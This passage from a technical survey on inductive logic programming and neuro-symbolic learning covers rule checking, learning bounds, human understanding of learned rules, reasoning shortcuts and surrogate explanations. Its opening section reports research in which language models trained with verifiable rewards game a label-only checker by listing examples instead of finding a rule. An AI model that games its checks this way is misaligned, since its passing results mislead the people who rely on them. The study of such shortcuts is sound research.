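The positive example is now `eastbound(t1)` and the negative one `eastbound(t2)`. Three hypotheses that pass on the original trains give different results:

| Hypothesis | After renaming |
|---|---|
| `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).` | Passes: derives `eastbound(t1)` and not `eastbound(t2)` |
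| `eastbound(train0).` | Fails: derives nothing about `t1` |
| `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0).` | Fails: no train has a car called `car0` |

The red-car rule is certain to pass. If we renamed the objects everywhere, including in H, every derivation would still work with the new names, and the rule would not change because it contains no object names.

Helff and colleagues call an answer a shortcut if it passes on the original task but fails after renaming. A task counts as solved only if the answer also passes after renaming. They count 40 shortcuts at levels 1 to 10 and 458 at levels 11 to 20. The table uses their detailed figures, which add up to 41 and 459.

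| Model | Solved at levels 16–20 | Shortcuts at levels 1–10 | Shortcuts at levels 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 1 | 82 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 37 | 331 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3 | 10 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Eight models without verifiable rewards | 0–14% | 0 | 0 |

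GPT-5 nano produced almost three quarters of the shortcuts, but the pattern holds without it. The other models together had 4 shortcuts in the easier half and 128 in the harder half. Models seem to fall back on lists when they can't find a rule.

GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it reasoned more. Helff and colleagues report 0 shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (83 in the detailed figures). However, high effort also raised the share of the hardest tasks that the model solved with a real rule, rather than a list, from 8% to 44%.

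The eight models trained without verifiable rewards, which include GPT-4o and the Ministral family, produced no shortcuts, even though they failed most of the hard tasks and so had many opportunities to use them. This suggests that training with verifiable rewards causes the shortcuts, but the comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI's training methods are not public, so Helff and colleagues had to presume which GPT models belong in which group. Two OLMo models trained with verifiable rewards also produced no shortcuts, although the successor to one of them, OLMo-3 32B, produced 13. That successor, OLMo-3.1, had a longer run of the same training.

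Helff and colleagues ran a controlled experiment that gives better evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the train tasks for about 500 steps, rewarding one copy for passing on the original task and the other for passing after renaming. In the first run, the scores on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 by the end. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. Training with a checker that tests only the labels can therefore lead a model to list examples, and a better checker can prevent this. The experiment used a single small model and one type of task, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

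### A task without negative examples

The opposite mistake is a rule that covers too much. Benterki and colleagues found an example when they tested ALBI, their system in which a language model proposes rules and Prolog checks them. The task was *Andersen's analysis*, which works out which variables in a computer program may point to which memory locations. It takes four rules, the hardest of which handles assignments through a pointer. After the C statement `*p = q`, whatever `p` points to may point to anything that `q` points to.

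The task came with positive examples only, so Prolog could reject a hypothesis for covering too little but never for covering too much. Three systems got different results:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the four textbook rules at the first attempt.
- Popper, which searches for the smallest hypothesis, found one that relied on coincidences in the background facts. According to Benterki and colleagues, it would fail on larger programs.
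- GPT 5.4 Pro had a correct rule, but damaged it when ALBI asked for a shorter version. The shorter version still passed the test.

In their overall results, Benterki and colleagues count the task as solved by every system. The preference for short rules, which protects against lists, did harm here because removing a condition shortens a rule and can only make it cover more. Without negative examples, nothing penalizes a rule for covering too much.

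Gemini's rules are right, but the examples don't show this, since wrong rules passed the same test. We can accept Gemini's rules because of what we know about pointers. Gemini may well have learned the rules from a textbook.

### A sequence of checks

Because no single check finds all of these faults, a sensible sequence is to test the hypothesis on held-out examples, rename the objects, add negative examples, delete background facts, and finally have an expert read the premises.

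*Held-out examples* are labelled examples that the learner never sees. They correspond to what philosophers call use-novel evidence, meaning facts that may already be known but that nobody used to construct the theory. For example, astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, but on one account Einstein didn't use this fact to build general relativity, so the theory got credit for explaining it. A hypothesis that only lists the training examples fails on held-out trains, because they aren't on the list. But if every red car in the data is also short, "has a short car" will do as well on held-out trains as "has a red car". And if someone tries many hypotheses on the same held-out trains and keeps the best one, those trains are no longer held out, because they were used to choose the hypothesis.

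*Renaming* needs no new labels, and a failure proves that the hypothesis depends on the names of particular objects. Passing proves much less, because every hypothesis without such names passes. A learner could list a separate combination of properties for each eastbound train, such as "has a short red car with three wheels", and the list would pass. Someone also has to decide which constants are names, such as a car's serial number, and which are properties, such as its position in the train. Renaming the predicates, as Benterki and colleagues did, shows whether the learner needed the meanings of the words, not whether its rule is good.

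Added negative examples are most useful when they differ from a positive example in only one respect. *SLR* can generate "mirror" negatives by copying eastbound trains and changing only the facts that the correct rule uses, because the program has that rule. For a real concept, someone has to guess which property might matter and then find out the label. For example, if car 0 of an eastbound train is red and short and car 1 is blue and long, a westbound train with a short blue car rules out "has a short car". Each new example removes only the rules that it contradicts, so a wrong rule that nobody thought of may still fit all the examples.

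Deleting background facts shows what a conclusion depends on. Without the fact `car_color(car0, red)`, the red-car rule no longer yields `eastbound(train0)`. The list still does, which shows that it doesn't use the train's properties. A derivation shows which facts it uses, but deletion also shows whether the conclusion follows without them. The same test works for the clauses of H. If every positive example still follows without a clause, as with the green-car clause, the examples don't justify keeping it. Deletion can't show whether the dependence exists outside the program, because a conclusion from the short-car rule depends on the car's length in the same way. In programs with negation, deleting a fact can also create new derivations, so the results are harder to interpret.

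In *expert reading*, an expert goes through the premises one at a time. An expert who knows that the railway sorts its trains by colour can reject the short-car rule even if every red car in the data is short. An expert on compilers would notice a points-to rule that works only by coincidence. The derivation does not supply a reason for the rule, and this is the only one of the five checks that tests whether there is one. But experts can accept a plausible rule that is false, and when the learned rule is a new discovery, nobody may know whether it is true.

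### What learning theory guarantees

We can use learning theory to work out how much confidence a good fit to the examples justifies. If a rule is wrong about more than 5% of trains, the chance that it is right about all of m randomly chosen trains is less than 0.95^m, which falls below 5% at m = 59. So if someone picks a rule and then tests it on 59 randomly chosen held-out trains without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most 5%.

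A learner that chooses among N hypotheses gives luck more chances. The probability that at least one hypothesis with an error rate above 5% fits all m training examples is at most N × 0.95^m. To keep this below 5%, the learner needs more examples, but not many more:

| Hypotheses to choose from | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (a rule tested on held-out examples) | 59 |
| 1,024 (all those with a description of 10 bits) | 194 |
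| 29,727 (Cropper and Morel's bound for single train rules) | 260 |
| 442 million (the same for one or two rules) | 447 |

In general, for an error rate of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

There are at most 2^L hypotheses with a description of L bits, so the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to L. In the simple code used earlier, the red-car rule takes 10 bits, but a list gets longer with every train. For 194 trains, half of them eastbound, the list would take about 930 bits, and the guarantee would require more than 12,000 trains. A list for that many trains would be far longer and would need even more examples, so the guarantee never applies to it.

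The guarantee holds only if the training examples are drawn independently at random from the same population as the future cases, the labels are correct, and someone fixes the set of hypotheses before looking at the labels. Even then, it limits only the error rate, so if every red car is short, the short-car rule gets the same guarantee as the red-car rule.

Shortness matters here only because there are few short hypotheses. Any 1,024 hypotheses chosen in advance would do equally well, even very long ones. The argument shows that when there are few candidates, a bad rule is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. It doesn't show that simple rules are more likely to be true, which fits Domingos's objection to Occam's razor.

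N is hard to determine when a language model writes the rules, because the model may go beyond the language bias, as ALBI's models did. Held-out examples are more practical here, because the calculation for a single finished rule doesn't depend on how the rule was found.

### Can people understand the rules?

Expert reading is useful only if the experts understand what they read. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie set a demanding standard called *ultra-strong machine learning*, which requires a program to teach people what it has learned so that they perform better than people who study only the examples. Several experiments have tested whether logic programs meet this standard by measuring whether people could apply a rule to new cases, which is easier to score than whether they could notice a false rule.

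*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported two experiments with cognitive science students who knew some Prolog. In one, 78 students read definitions of four family relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Each definition used the name `p` for its relation, and for some students the predicates for "father" and "mother" also had meaningless names. The students answered seven questions about each relation and tried to name it.

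Familiar names made the programs easier to understand. Students who recognised a relation also answered more questions correctly. For "ancestor", which has a recursive definition, the 32 of 78 students who named it correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, while those who named it wrongly averaged 3.08. The direction of the effect is unclear, since answering the questions may have helped students find the name.

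An invented predicate for "parent" shortens the definition of great-grandparent from eight rules to three, but a shorter program is not always easier to read. Even for this relation, the predicate improved students' scores only when the names were meaningless and the students had to name the relation last, and the effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

The other experiment tested Michie's standard directly. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a fictitious chemistry problem and gave it to 43 students. Of these, 22 tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they saw the rules that the program Metagol had learned from the same examples, their average rose to 5.24. A separate group of 21 students, who saw the rules without first looking for them, averaged 4.33,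 which was not significantly different from 5.24.

The rules clearly helped, but the students didn't have to judge whether the rules were correct, so they might have applied a wrong rule just as faithfully.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that explanations can also make people worse at a task. Their program learned to win at noughts and crosses. Trials with the ordinary game showed no consistent effect, probably in part because many adults already played it well. So the researchers disguised it as the *Island Game*, in which players occupy territories and win by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

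The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online whose initial performance was neither very good nor very bad. Everyone chose moves in 15 test positions, practised on nine others, then took another test. During practice, half of them saw only the correct moves, and the other half also saw explanations in words and pictures based on the learned rules. The effect depended on how many of their own moves the players needed to win:

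| Moves needed to win | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| One | No significant difference |
| Two | Better performance (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Worse performance (p = 0.005) |

A *pair* is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none, so that your opponent can't block both. The rule for winning in three moves builds on this one and has seven clauses when written out in full.

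To explain the results, Ai and colleagues proposed a "cognitive window". An explanation does harm if it is one of too many possible explanations for a person to search through, and it doesn't help if applying it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem without it. From the players' written descriptions of their strategies, Ai and colleagues estimated that the online participants could take in about two clauses and a group of students about four. By their formula, there are 1,024 possible programs with two clauses, about a million with four and 34 billion with seven. However, these limits came from the experiments they are meant to explain, and the student group was very small, so the window still needs an independent test. Teaching a long rule in parts may help. A follow-up, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), suggests that a good order of lessons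 helps people by reducing the number of examples they need.

Researchers wrote the explanations in these experiments by hand or with templates, which takes work for every new subject. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate this step. A logic learner learned to locate a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that comes closest to halving the number of possible faults. Language models then translated the learned program into plain English. Three models, including the two that had written the final explanations, rated these explanations higher than the hand-made templates from earlier studies.

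The explanations didn't measurably help people choose tests. The analysis included 144 of the 150 people recruited online. Of these, 40 received no explanation, 62 received one written by language models, and 42 received a concise one written by experts. All of them practised on circuits, then chose tests for circuits, for water pipes with a blockage, and for finding a number in an ordered list. They were scored on how much information each chosen test would provide. The groups' scores didn't differ significantly in any of the three settings (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

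Ai and colleagues also report an analysis, which they describe as exploratory, of the 56 people who did best on the first question. On circuits, those given expert explanations did much better than those given none, while explanations from language models again made no difference. Because the analysis divides people by their answer to a single question, its result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next experiment. The language models are also outdated, and newer ones may write better explanations.

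High scores from the judges didn't guarantee a correct explanation either. Ai and colleagues read the best-rated explanations for one part of the strategy and found that some ignored the circuit's structure, which determines the parts that a test can check.

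## Deriving labels from facts that a neural network supplies

The derivations so far started from facts that someone had written down, such as `red(car0)`. If the input is a photograph of a train, a program first has to recognise the cars and their colours. Neural networks do this well, so a network can turn the image into facts with probabilities, and a logic program can then derive the label from those facts.

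*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) surveys such systems, which researchers call *neuro-symbolic*. In this literature, a "concept" is anything the network recognises, such as the colour of a car, and the "label" is what the rules derive. The training data usually contain only images and labels, because having people mark every concept in every image is expensive. The network therefore has to learn the concepts from the labels and the rules, and it can get concepts wrong even when every label is correct.

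### Adding handwritten digits

DeepProbLog, introduced in 2018, extends ProbLog with facts whose probabilities come from a neural network. Its best-known task is to add two handwritten digits. Each training example consists of two images and their sum, and nothing tells the network which digit either image shows. The program needs only one rule:

```
addition(X, Y, S) :- digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), S is A + B.
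```

For each image, the network outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit. Suppose the images show a 3 and a 2, so the label is 5. A partly trained network might give the first image a probability of 0.6 for 3, 0.3 for 5 and 0.1 for 8, and the second image 0.7 for 2, 0.2 for 7 and 0.1 for 0.

The program adds up the probabilities of all digit pairs that give the label:

P(sum is s) = sum over all a of P(first digit is a) × P(second digit is s − a)

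Six pairs add up to 5, but only two have a positive probability here. "3 and 2" has probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and "5 and 0" has probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. No two pairs can be right at once, so the success probability of the label is the sum, 0.45.

Training tries to raise this number. The formula contains only additions and multiplications, so the program can calculate how a small change in each output would affect the result, and pass this information back to the network. For each digit, the correction is the difference between its current probability and its probability given that the sum is 5:

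| The first image shows | Current probability | Probability given that the sum is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.42 / 0.45 = 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.03 / 0.45 = 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0 |

Training changes the network's parameters so that the values in the middle column move toward those in the last one. The calculation resembles the expectation step of EM, but its result is used to adjust a network instead of a rule's probability. If the network had started out favouring "4 and 1", the same calculation would have strengthened that reading, and only examples with other sums could have corrected it.

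The number of concept combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Like ProbLog, DeepProbLog compiles the derivations into a compact form, which helps in many cases but not in the worst ones.

Some neuro-symbolic systems do not derive their predictions. *Semantic loss*, for example, uses the rules only during training, to penalise a network for concepts and labels that contradict each other. The trained network can then output a label directly, so there is no derivation to inspect, and the label may break the rules.

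### When the rules are fitted too

In digit addition, a person writes the rule and training changes only the network. *Differentiable rule learning* also fits the rules by gradient descent. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2018) describes an influential early system. It generates candidate rules from templates and gives a weight to each possible definition of a predicate. It applies all the definitions at once, averages their conclusions by weight, and adjusts the weights until the result matches the labels.

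In the two-train problem, the red-car rule and a blue-car rule might each start with weight 0.5, which would make both trains eastbound to degree 0.5. Only train 0 should be eastbound, so training shifts weight toward the red-car rule. Until the weights settle, each conclusion blends several rules and has no single derivation. Keeping only the rule with the highest weight gives an ordinary logic program, but its results may differ from the blended ones.

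Phua's foundation model from 2026 is an attempt to avoid the retraining that such systems usually need for new predicates.

Learning the rules and the network together leaves more room for error. Suppose the input is photographs of the two trains, and the network confuses red with blue. With a fixed red-car rule, the system would predict that train 0 goes west, and training would correct the network. But if the rule is also learned, training can produce the rule "a train with a blue car goes east", and the two mistakes cancel out. Samuele Bortolotti and colleagues named this a *joint reasoning shortcut* in 2025.

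### Correct labels from false premises

Even fixed rules do not always expose such a confusion. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images labelled with what the car may do. The car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise it may go:

```
stop(I) :- pedestrian(I).
stop(I) :- red_light(I).
```

Suppose the network outputs `red_light` whenever it sees either a red light or a pedestrian. For an image with a pedestrian and no traffic light, the derivation is:

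```
1. red_light(image1).                    from the network
2. stop(image1) :- red_light(image1).    from B
3. stop(image1).                         from 1 and 2
```

The conclusion is true and the logic is valid, but the premise is false. The same happens with all the other pedestrians, so the system gets every label right and training has no label errors to correct.

The mistake matters when someone reuses the network with different rules. For example, an ambulance is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, but one whose software uses this network will also drive on when a pedestrian is in the road.

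A remapping assigns a reading to each combination of concepts that an image can contain. It is a *reasoning shortcut* if at least one reading is wrong but the rules still derive the correct label for every combination in the training data.

### Counting the remappings

The driving example has four combinations:

| The image shows | Correct label | Readings that give this label |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
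| Only a pedestrian | Stop | Only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both |
| Only a red light | Stop | The same three |
| Both | Stop | The same three |

The choices are independent, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings preserve every label. One is correct, and the other 26 are shortcuts. In general, a label that follows from M combinations multiplies the count by M^M. If the car also had to stop for a third kind of hazard, seven combinations would lead to "stop", and there would be 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts.

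The count also depends on the training data and on how the network processes an image. For example, suppose a network has to learn digits from just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and reads each image separately. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 remappings of these four digits fit the data. More information reduces the number:

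| Training information | Remappings that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 | 59 |
| The sums, and whether the first digit is greater | 15 | 14 |
| The sums and the products | 4 | 3 |
| The sums, the products and the comparison | 1 | 0 |
| The two sums, plus 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

Exchanging 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product, so the two together do not leave only the correct reading, contrary to what Marconato and colleagues state. The comparison settles the order. The last row shows that choosing better examples can be as effective as adding tasks: 5 + 5 determines the reading of 5, which determines 4, and 5 + 3 determines 3, which determines 2.

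### When the knowledge fixes the concepts

If two combinations of concepts lead to the same label, a sufficiently flexible network can fit the labels perfectly and still confuse the combinations, even with unlimited data. But suppose the image determines the concepts, the concepts determine the label, and the system uses probabilistic logic. If there are then no shortcuts, any network that reaches the best possible fit has learned the right concepts for the kinds of images in the training data.

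The count can be zero even when many combinations share a label, if a single network reads all the parts of an input separately. A 2023 theorem by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth gives a simple test for this case. A task passes if inputs that repeat one concept, such as two 3s, have a different label for each concept. Digit addition passes because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, up to 9 + 9 have ten different sums. The *XOR* task, whose label is whether two binary digits differ, fails because "0 and 0" and "1 and 1" have the same label. A network that swaps 0 and 1 throughout therefore gets every label right.

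Passing the test guarantees that the concept errors shrink as the label errors do, but they may shrink slowly. For two digits, the bound on the concept error is proportional to the square root of the label error, so the label error must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound.

Some tasks can never determine the concepts a network learns, however many examples it sees. A Sudoku board stays valid if we consistently exchange its digits, such as by turning every 1 into a 2 and every 2 into a 1. A network that only learns whether 4 × 4 boards are valid therefore has 4! − 1 = 23 shortcuts that relabel the digits. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) tested a system on this task without giving it labelled digits. It classified 76% of the boards correctly but only 32% of the digits.

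For larger tasks, it can be hard to find out whether any shortcuts exist. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, studied tasks in which each concept should correspond to exactly one output of the network. They proved three results:

- Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is *coNP-complete*. One wrong mapping that fits the rules is enough to show that a task has a shortcut, and a program can check it quickly. Showing that none exists is as hard as showing that a logical formula can never be true.
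- Counting the shortcuts is *#P-complete*, which puts it among the hardest problems in the class of counting problems that also makes success probabilities hard to compute.
- Given a list of possible extra constraints, finding the smallest selection that removes every shortcut is *NP-hard*.

Checking only whether two concepts can be swapped can miss shortcuts. Suppose three images should be read as 0, 1 and 2, and two rules require the second and third numbers each to be one more than the number before, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two numbers breaks a rule, but the readings "1, 2, 0" and "2, 0, 1" satisfy both rules, so the task has two shortcuts.

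### Finding shortcuts in practice

These are worst-case results, and a search for shortcuts can still be fast. Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that looks for alternative mappings before anyone trains a network, and stops after 10,000. Each search took less than 0.6 seconds on their eight benchmark tasks. A second program removed shortcuts by fixing the correct reading of one output at a time:

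| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts | Readings fixed to remove all shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two digits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Digit addition with restricted pairs (MNIST-EvenOdd) | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Patterns of shapes (Kandinsky) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| Driving (SDD-OIA) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | Failed |

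In the BDD-OIA task, the repair had to fix all 21 outputs, so the rules did not help identify the concepts. However, the driving and Kandinsky tests used only a few artificial examples, and the full training data might rule out some of the shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues link the failure on SDD-OIA to the hardness of minimal repair, but a problem with the encoding or the program seems more likely, because each step fixes another output and fixing all 21 should leave only one mapping.

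The most direct way to test whether a trained network has learned the intended concepts is to label the concepts in some images and compare those labels with the network's predictions. Without concept labels, we can train several networks from different starting points and see whether they agree on the concepts. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) trained 20 networks on the XOR task. All 20 learned to predict the XOR labels, but 11 had swapped 0 and 1. If each network has an even chance of learning the swap, five networks will all agree only about 6% of the time. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

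### Remedies and their costs

Labelling concepts during training is the most direct remedy, but in the worst case someone has to label every combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Cheaper methods often work only together. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, compared several on MNIST-EvenOdd, where both digits in a training pair are even or both are odd. The scores below are for DeepProbLog. They measure how well the network recognises the digits, and a perfect score is 1:

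| Remedy | Concept score (F1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.04 |
| Make the network reconstruct the images from its concepts | 0.07 |
| Encourage the network to use all the digits | 0.01 |
| Label every 4 and every 9 | 0.01 |
| Label every 4 and 9, and encourage all the digits | 0.96 |
| All three methods | 0.98 |
| Prototypes, with one labelled image per digit | 0.96 |

The last method turns each image into a list of numbers, treated as a point in space. The average position of a concept's labelled examples is called its *prototype*. The network calculates the probability that a new image belongs to each concept from the image's distance to each prototype, so the labelled images influence how the network classifies every other image throughout training. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia used the same labelled images only for pretraining, along with more than 150 altered copies, the score was 0.55.

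The method needs an example of every concept. On a task with shapes and colours, DeepProbLog with prototypes scored 0.94 when every concept had a labelled image, 0.65 when one had none, and 0.42 when two had none. It helped much less with real driving images, where labelling 126 images for 21 concepts each raised the score only from 0.08 to 0.16, and the score varied widely between runs.

Galván-López and colleagues combined prototypes with stored combinations of concepts that satisfy the rules. Their system recognised 96% of the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd, compared with 85% for semantic loss with prototypes, and took 14% less time per round of training. On Sudoku, it took about half the time with similar accuracy. The lead on digits is uncertain because Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98% for semantic loss with prototypes. Galván-López and colleagues did not test their system on driving.

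Extra constraints need no labelled concepts. For example, a rule that red and green lights exclude each other stops the network from reading a pedestrian at a green light as a red light, if the training images include such scenes and the network recognises the green light. Another constraint, that different images of digits must have different readings, reduces the number of shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd from 35 to one. But no extra rule about addition can help with digits, because the existing rule is complete.

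More tasks can also help, as the products and comparisons did, although someone has to collect the additional labels. Processing objects separately is useful too. In the XOR task, a network has 15 shortcuts if it reads both digits at once, but only one if it reads them separately. For driving images, a program would first have to find the objects, and it may make mistakes.

If some shortcuts remain, the system can still show which concepts are uncertain. A method called bears trains several networks to favor different shortcuts. One might classify pedestrians as red lights, while another classifies red lights as pedestrians. Averaging their outputs gives uncertain predictions for both concepts but a confident one for green lights, which the networks classify the same way. Five to ten networks are usually enough, but training them takes more computation than training one. The uncertain concepts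 are also the best ones for people to label next.

A single network often can't express this uncertainty, because most systems treat the concepts in an image as independent. In the XOR task, suppose the images show a 1 and a 0. We know from the label only that the digits differ, so a well-calibrated network would give "1 and 0" and "0 and 1" probability 0.5 each. But if the network treats the digits as independent and gives each a 0.5 probability of being 1, all four pairs get probability 0.25, and the correct label gets only 0.5. The network can give the correct label probability 1 only by assigning all the probability to one of the two pairs. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that this limitation applies to nearly all useful tasks with shortcuts.

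A network that assigns probabilities to whole pairs of digits had an average gap of 7 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy, compared with 55 for the independent network, and it still got 99.7% of the labels right. On a similar task without shortcuts, however, it identified only 76% of the concepts correctly, while the independent network identified 99.9%.

### What the derivation certifies

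In these systems, a derivation shows that the label follows from the concepts. For example, it shows that the car must stop if the image contains a red light. The derivation gives no evidence that the network identified the concepts correctly, which depends on the network's parameters. A high probability for `red_light(image1)` isn't sufficient evidence either, because a network that has learned a shortcut can assign a high probability to a false concept. The evidence has to come from images with labelled concepts, taken in conditions like those in which people will use the system.

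The same limit applies to formal proofs about a whole system. Someone might prove that a car stops whenever `pedestrian` is true. If the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the theorem still holds, but it does not establish what the car does when a person is in the road.

However, the derivation does show which premise to check. If the car stops in front of a pedestrian and the derivation lists "red light" as the reason, a passenger can tell that the network misread the scene. The label "stop" alone would not reveal the mistake, because stopping was correct.

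## Explaining an already trained statistical model by derivations

In the driving systems, a network recognised pedestrians and red lights, and a written rule derived the decision to stop. Most statistical models contain no such rules. Language models and networks trained only on inputs and labels turn numbers into other numbers, so a derivation of their output has to be constructed after training, from either the model's behaviour or its parameters.

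### Fitting rules to a model's outputs

The usual way to work from behaviour is to fit a *surrogate*, a readable set of rules that imitates the model. With inductive logic programming, this takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of cases and record its outputs.
2. Describe each case with predicates from the background knowledge.
3. Learn rules, using the recorded outputs as labels.
4. Count how often the rules and the model give the same output.

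The surrogate's *fidelity* is the share of agreements in the last step. If a network sorts 20 photographed trains and the red-car rule gives the same answer for 18 of them, the rule's fidelity is 0.9. The trains' true directions don't affect this number. If the network is wrong about the other two trains, the rule is more accurate than the network, but its fidelity is still 0.9.

Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2018), in *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, applied this method to neural networks whose inputs are true-or-false features defined in first-order logic, such as whether a molecule contains a seven-membered ring connected to a lactone ring. The networks had roughly 2,000 to 7,000 such inputs. A short set of rules is unlikely to reproduce all the predictions of a network this large, so they explained one prediction at a time. For each test case,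 they recorded the network's predictions for the training cases that differed from it in at most five features, then searched for the combination of features that best reproduced those predictions.

The seven tasks concerned the effects of chemicals and the comparison of Alzheimer's drugs:

| Task | Network's accuracy | Neighbours per case | Conditions per rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations | 91% | 5 | 1 | 0.99 |
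| Cancer | 68% | 3 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Toxicity (DssTox) | 70% | 19 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Alzheimer's drugs: amine | 89% | 9 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Alzheimer's drugs: choline | 81% | 14 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Alzheimer's drugs: scop | 82% | 8 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Alzheimer's drugs: toxic | 93% | 12 | 2 | 0.94 |

The numbers of neighbours and conditions are averages, rounded up. In the cancer task, the rules reproduced almost all of the network's predictions, although about a third of those predictions were wrong.

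Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, tried to describe everything an agent does. In one of their tasks, two agents learn by trial and error to deliver shelves in a simulated warehouse. Each can move forward, turn left, turn right, or load and unload a shelf. The researchers translated each recorded situation into predicates, and a learner called ILASP looked for the shortest rules that led from the situations to the agents' actions. One of the rules, slightly rewritten, was:

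```
forward :- ego(n), good_shelf(north, D), D <= 1.
```

It means that an agent moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf ready for delivery is at most one cell to the north.

This rule is sensible, but the whole set of rules accounts for only a small part of what the agents do. The rules matched about 8% of the agents' actions early in training and almost 30% by the end. Picking one of the four actions at random would match 25%. The measure is also lenient, because it doesn't penalize the rules for deriving actions that the agent didn't take.

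Among single actions, the match improved a great deal for loading but hardly at all for movement, perhaps because an agent can replace one movement with others, such as a right turn with three left turns. The rules for loading also still matched well in larger warehouses.

### Why fidelity does not show that a model uses the rules

High fidelity can be easy to achieve. For one molecule in the cancer task, about 400 of some 2,000 features were true. Suppose it had three neighbours, the average for this task. Each neighbour differs from the molecule in at most five features, so at least 385 of the true features are also true of all three neighbours. If the network puts all four molecules in the same class, each of these shared features gives a one-condition rule with perfect fidelity, but at most a few of those rules can resemble what the network computes.

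Srinivasan and colleagues used an expert's ranking of predicates by relevance to choose among equally good rules. The ranking affected the choice for 77% of the explanations in the cancer task and 82% in the mutation task. It makes the rules more meaningful to a chemist, but it is information about chemistry, not about the network. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that causality plays no explicit part in their explanations.

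More queries can help. For instance, a picture of a short blue car would show whether a network responds to colour or only to length. Such tests are easier for a surrogate than for a rule about real trains, because the network supplies the label and nobody has to find out where the train went.

Even perfect agreement on every possible input would leave the computation open. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. Its six components compute

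x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₂ ⊕ x₂,

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network then combines the six results with ⊕. Everything except x₂ cancels out, so the output always equals x₂.

The rule "the output is 1 if x₂ is 1" therefore has perfect fidelity, but it omits x₁, which four of the six components use. Looking inside the network doesn't identify a single explanation either, because the first component alone gives the right output, and so do the second and fourth together.

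### When an output has a hundred small reasons

Surrogate rules are short when a few features settle the output. Suppose instead that a logistic regression has a hundred true-or-false features. Its score, the log-odds, starts at 0, and each true feature adds 0.05:

| True features | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 44 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| 92 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.993 |

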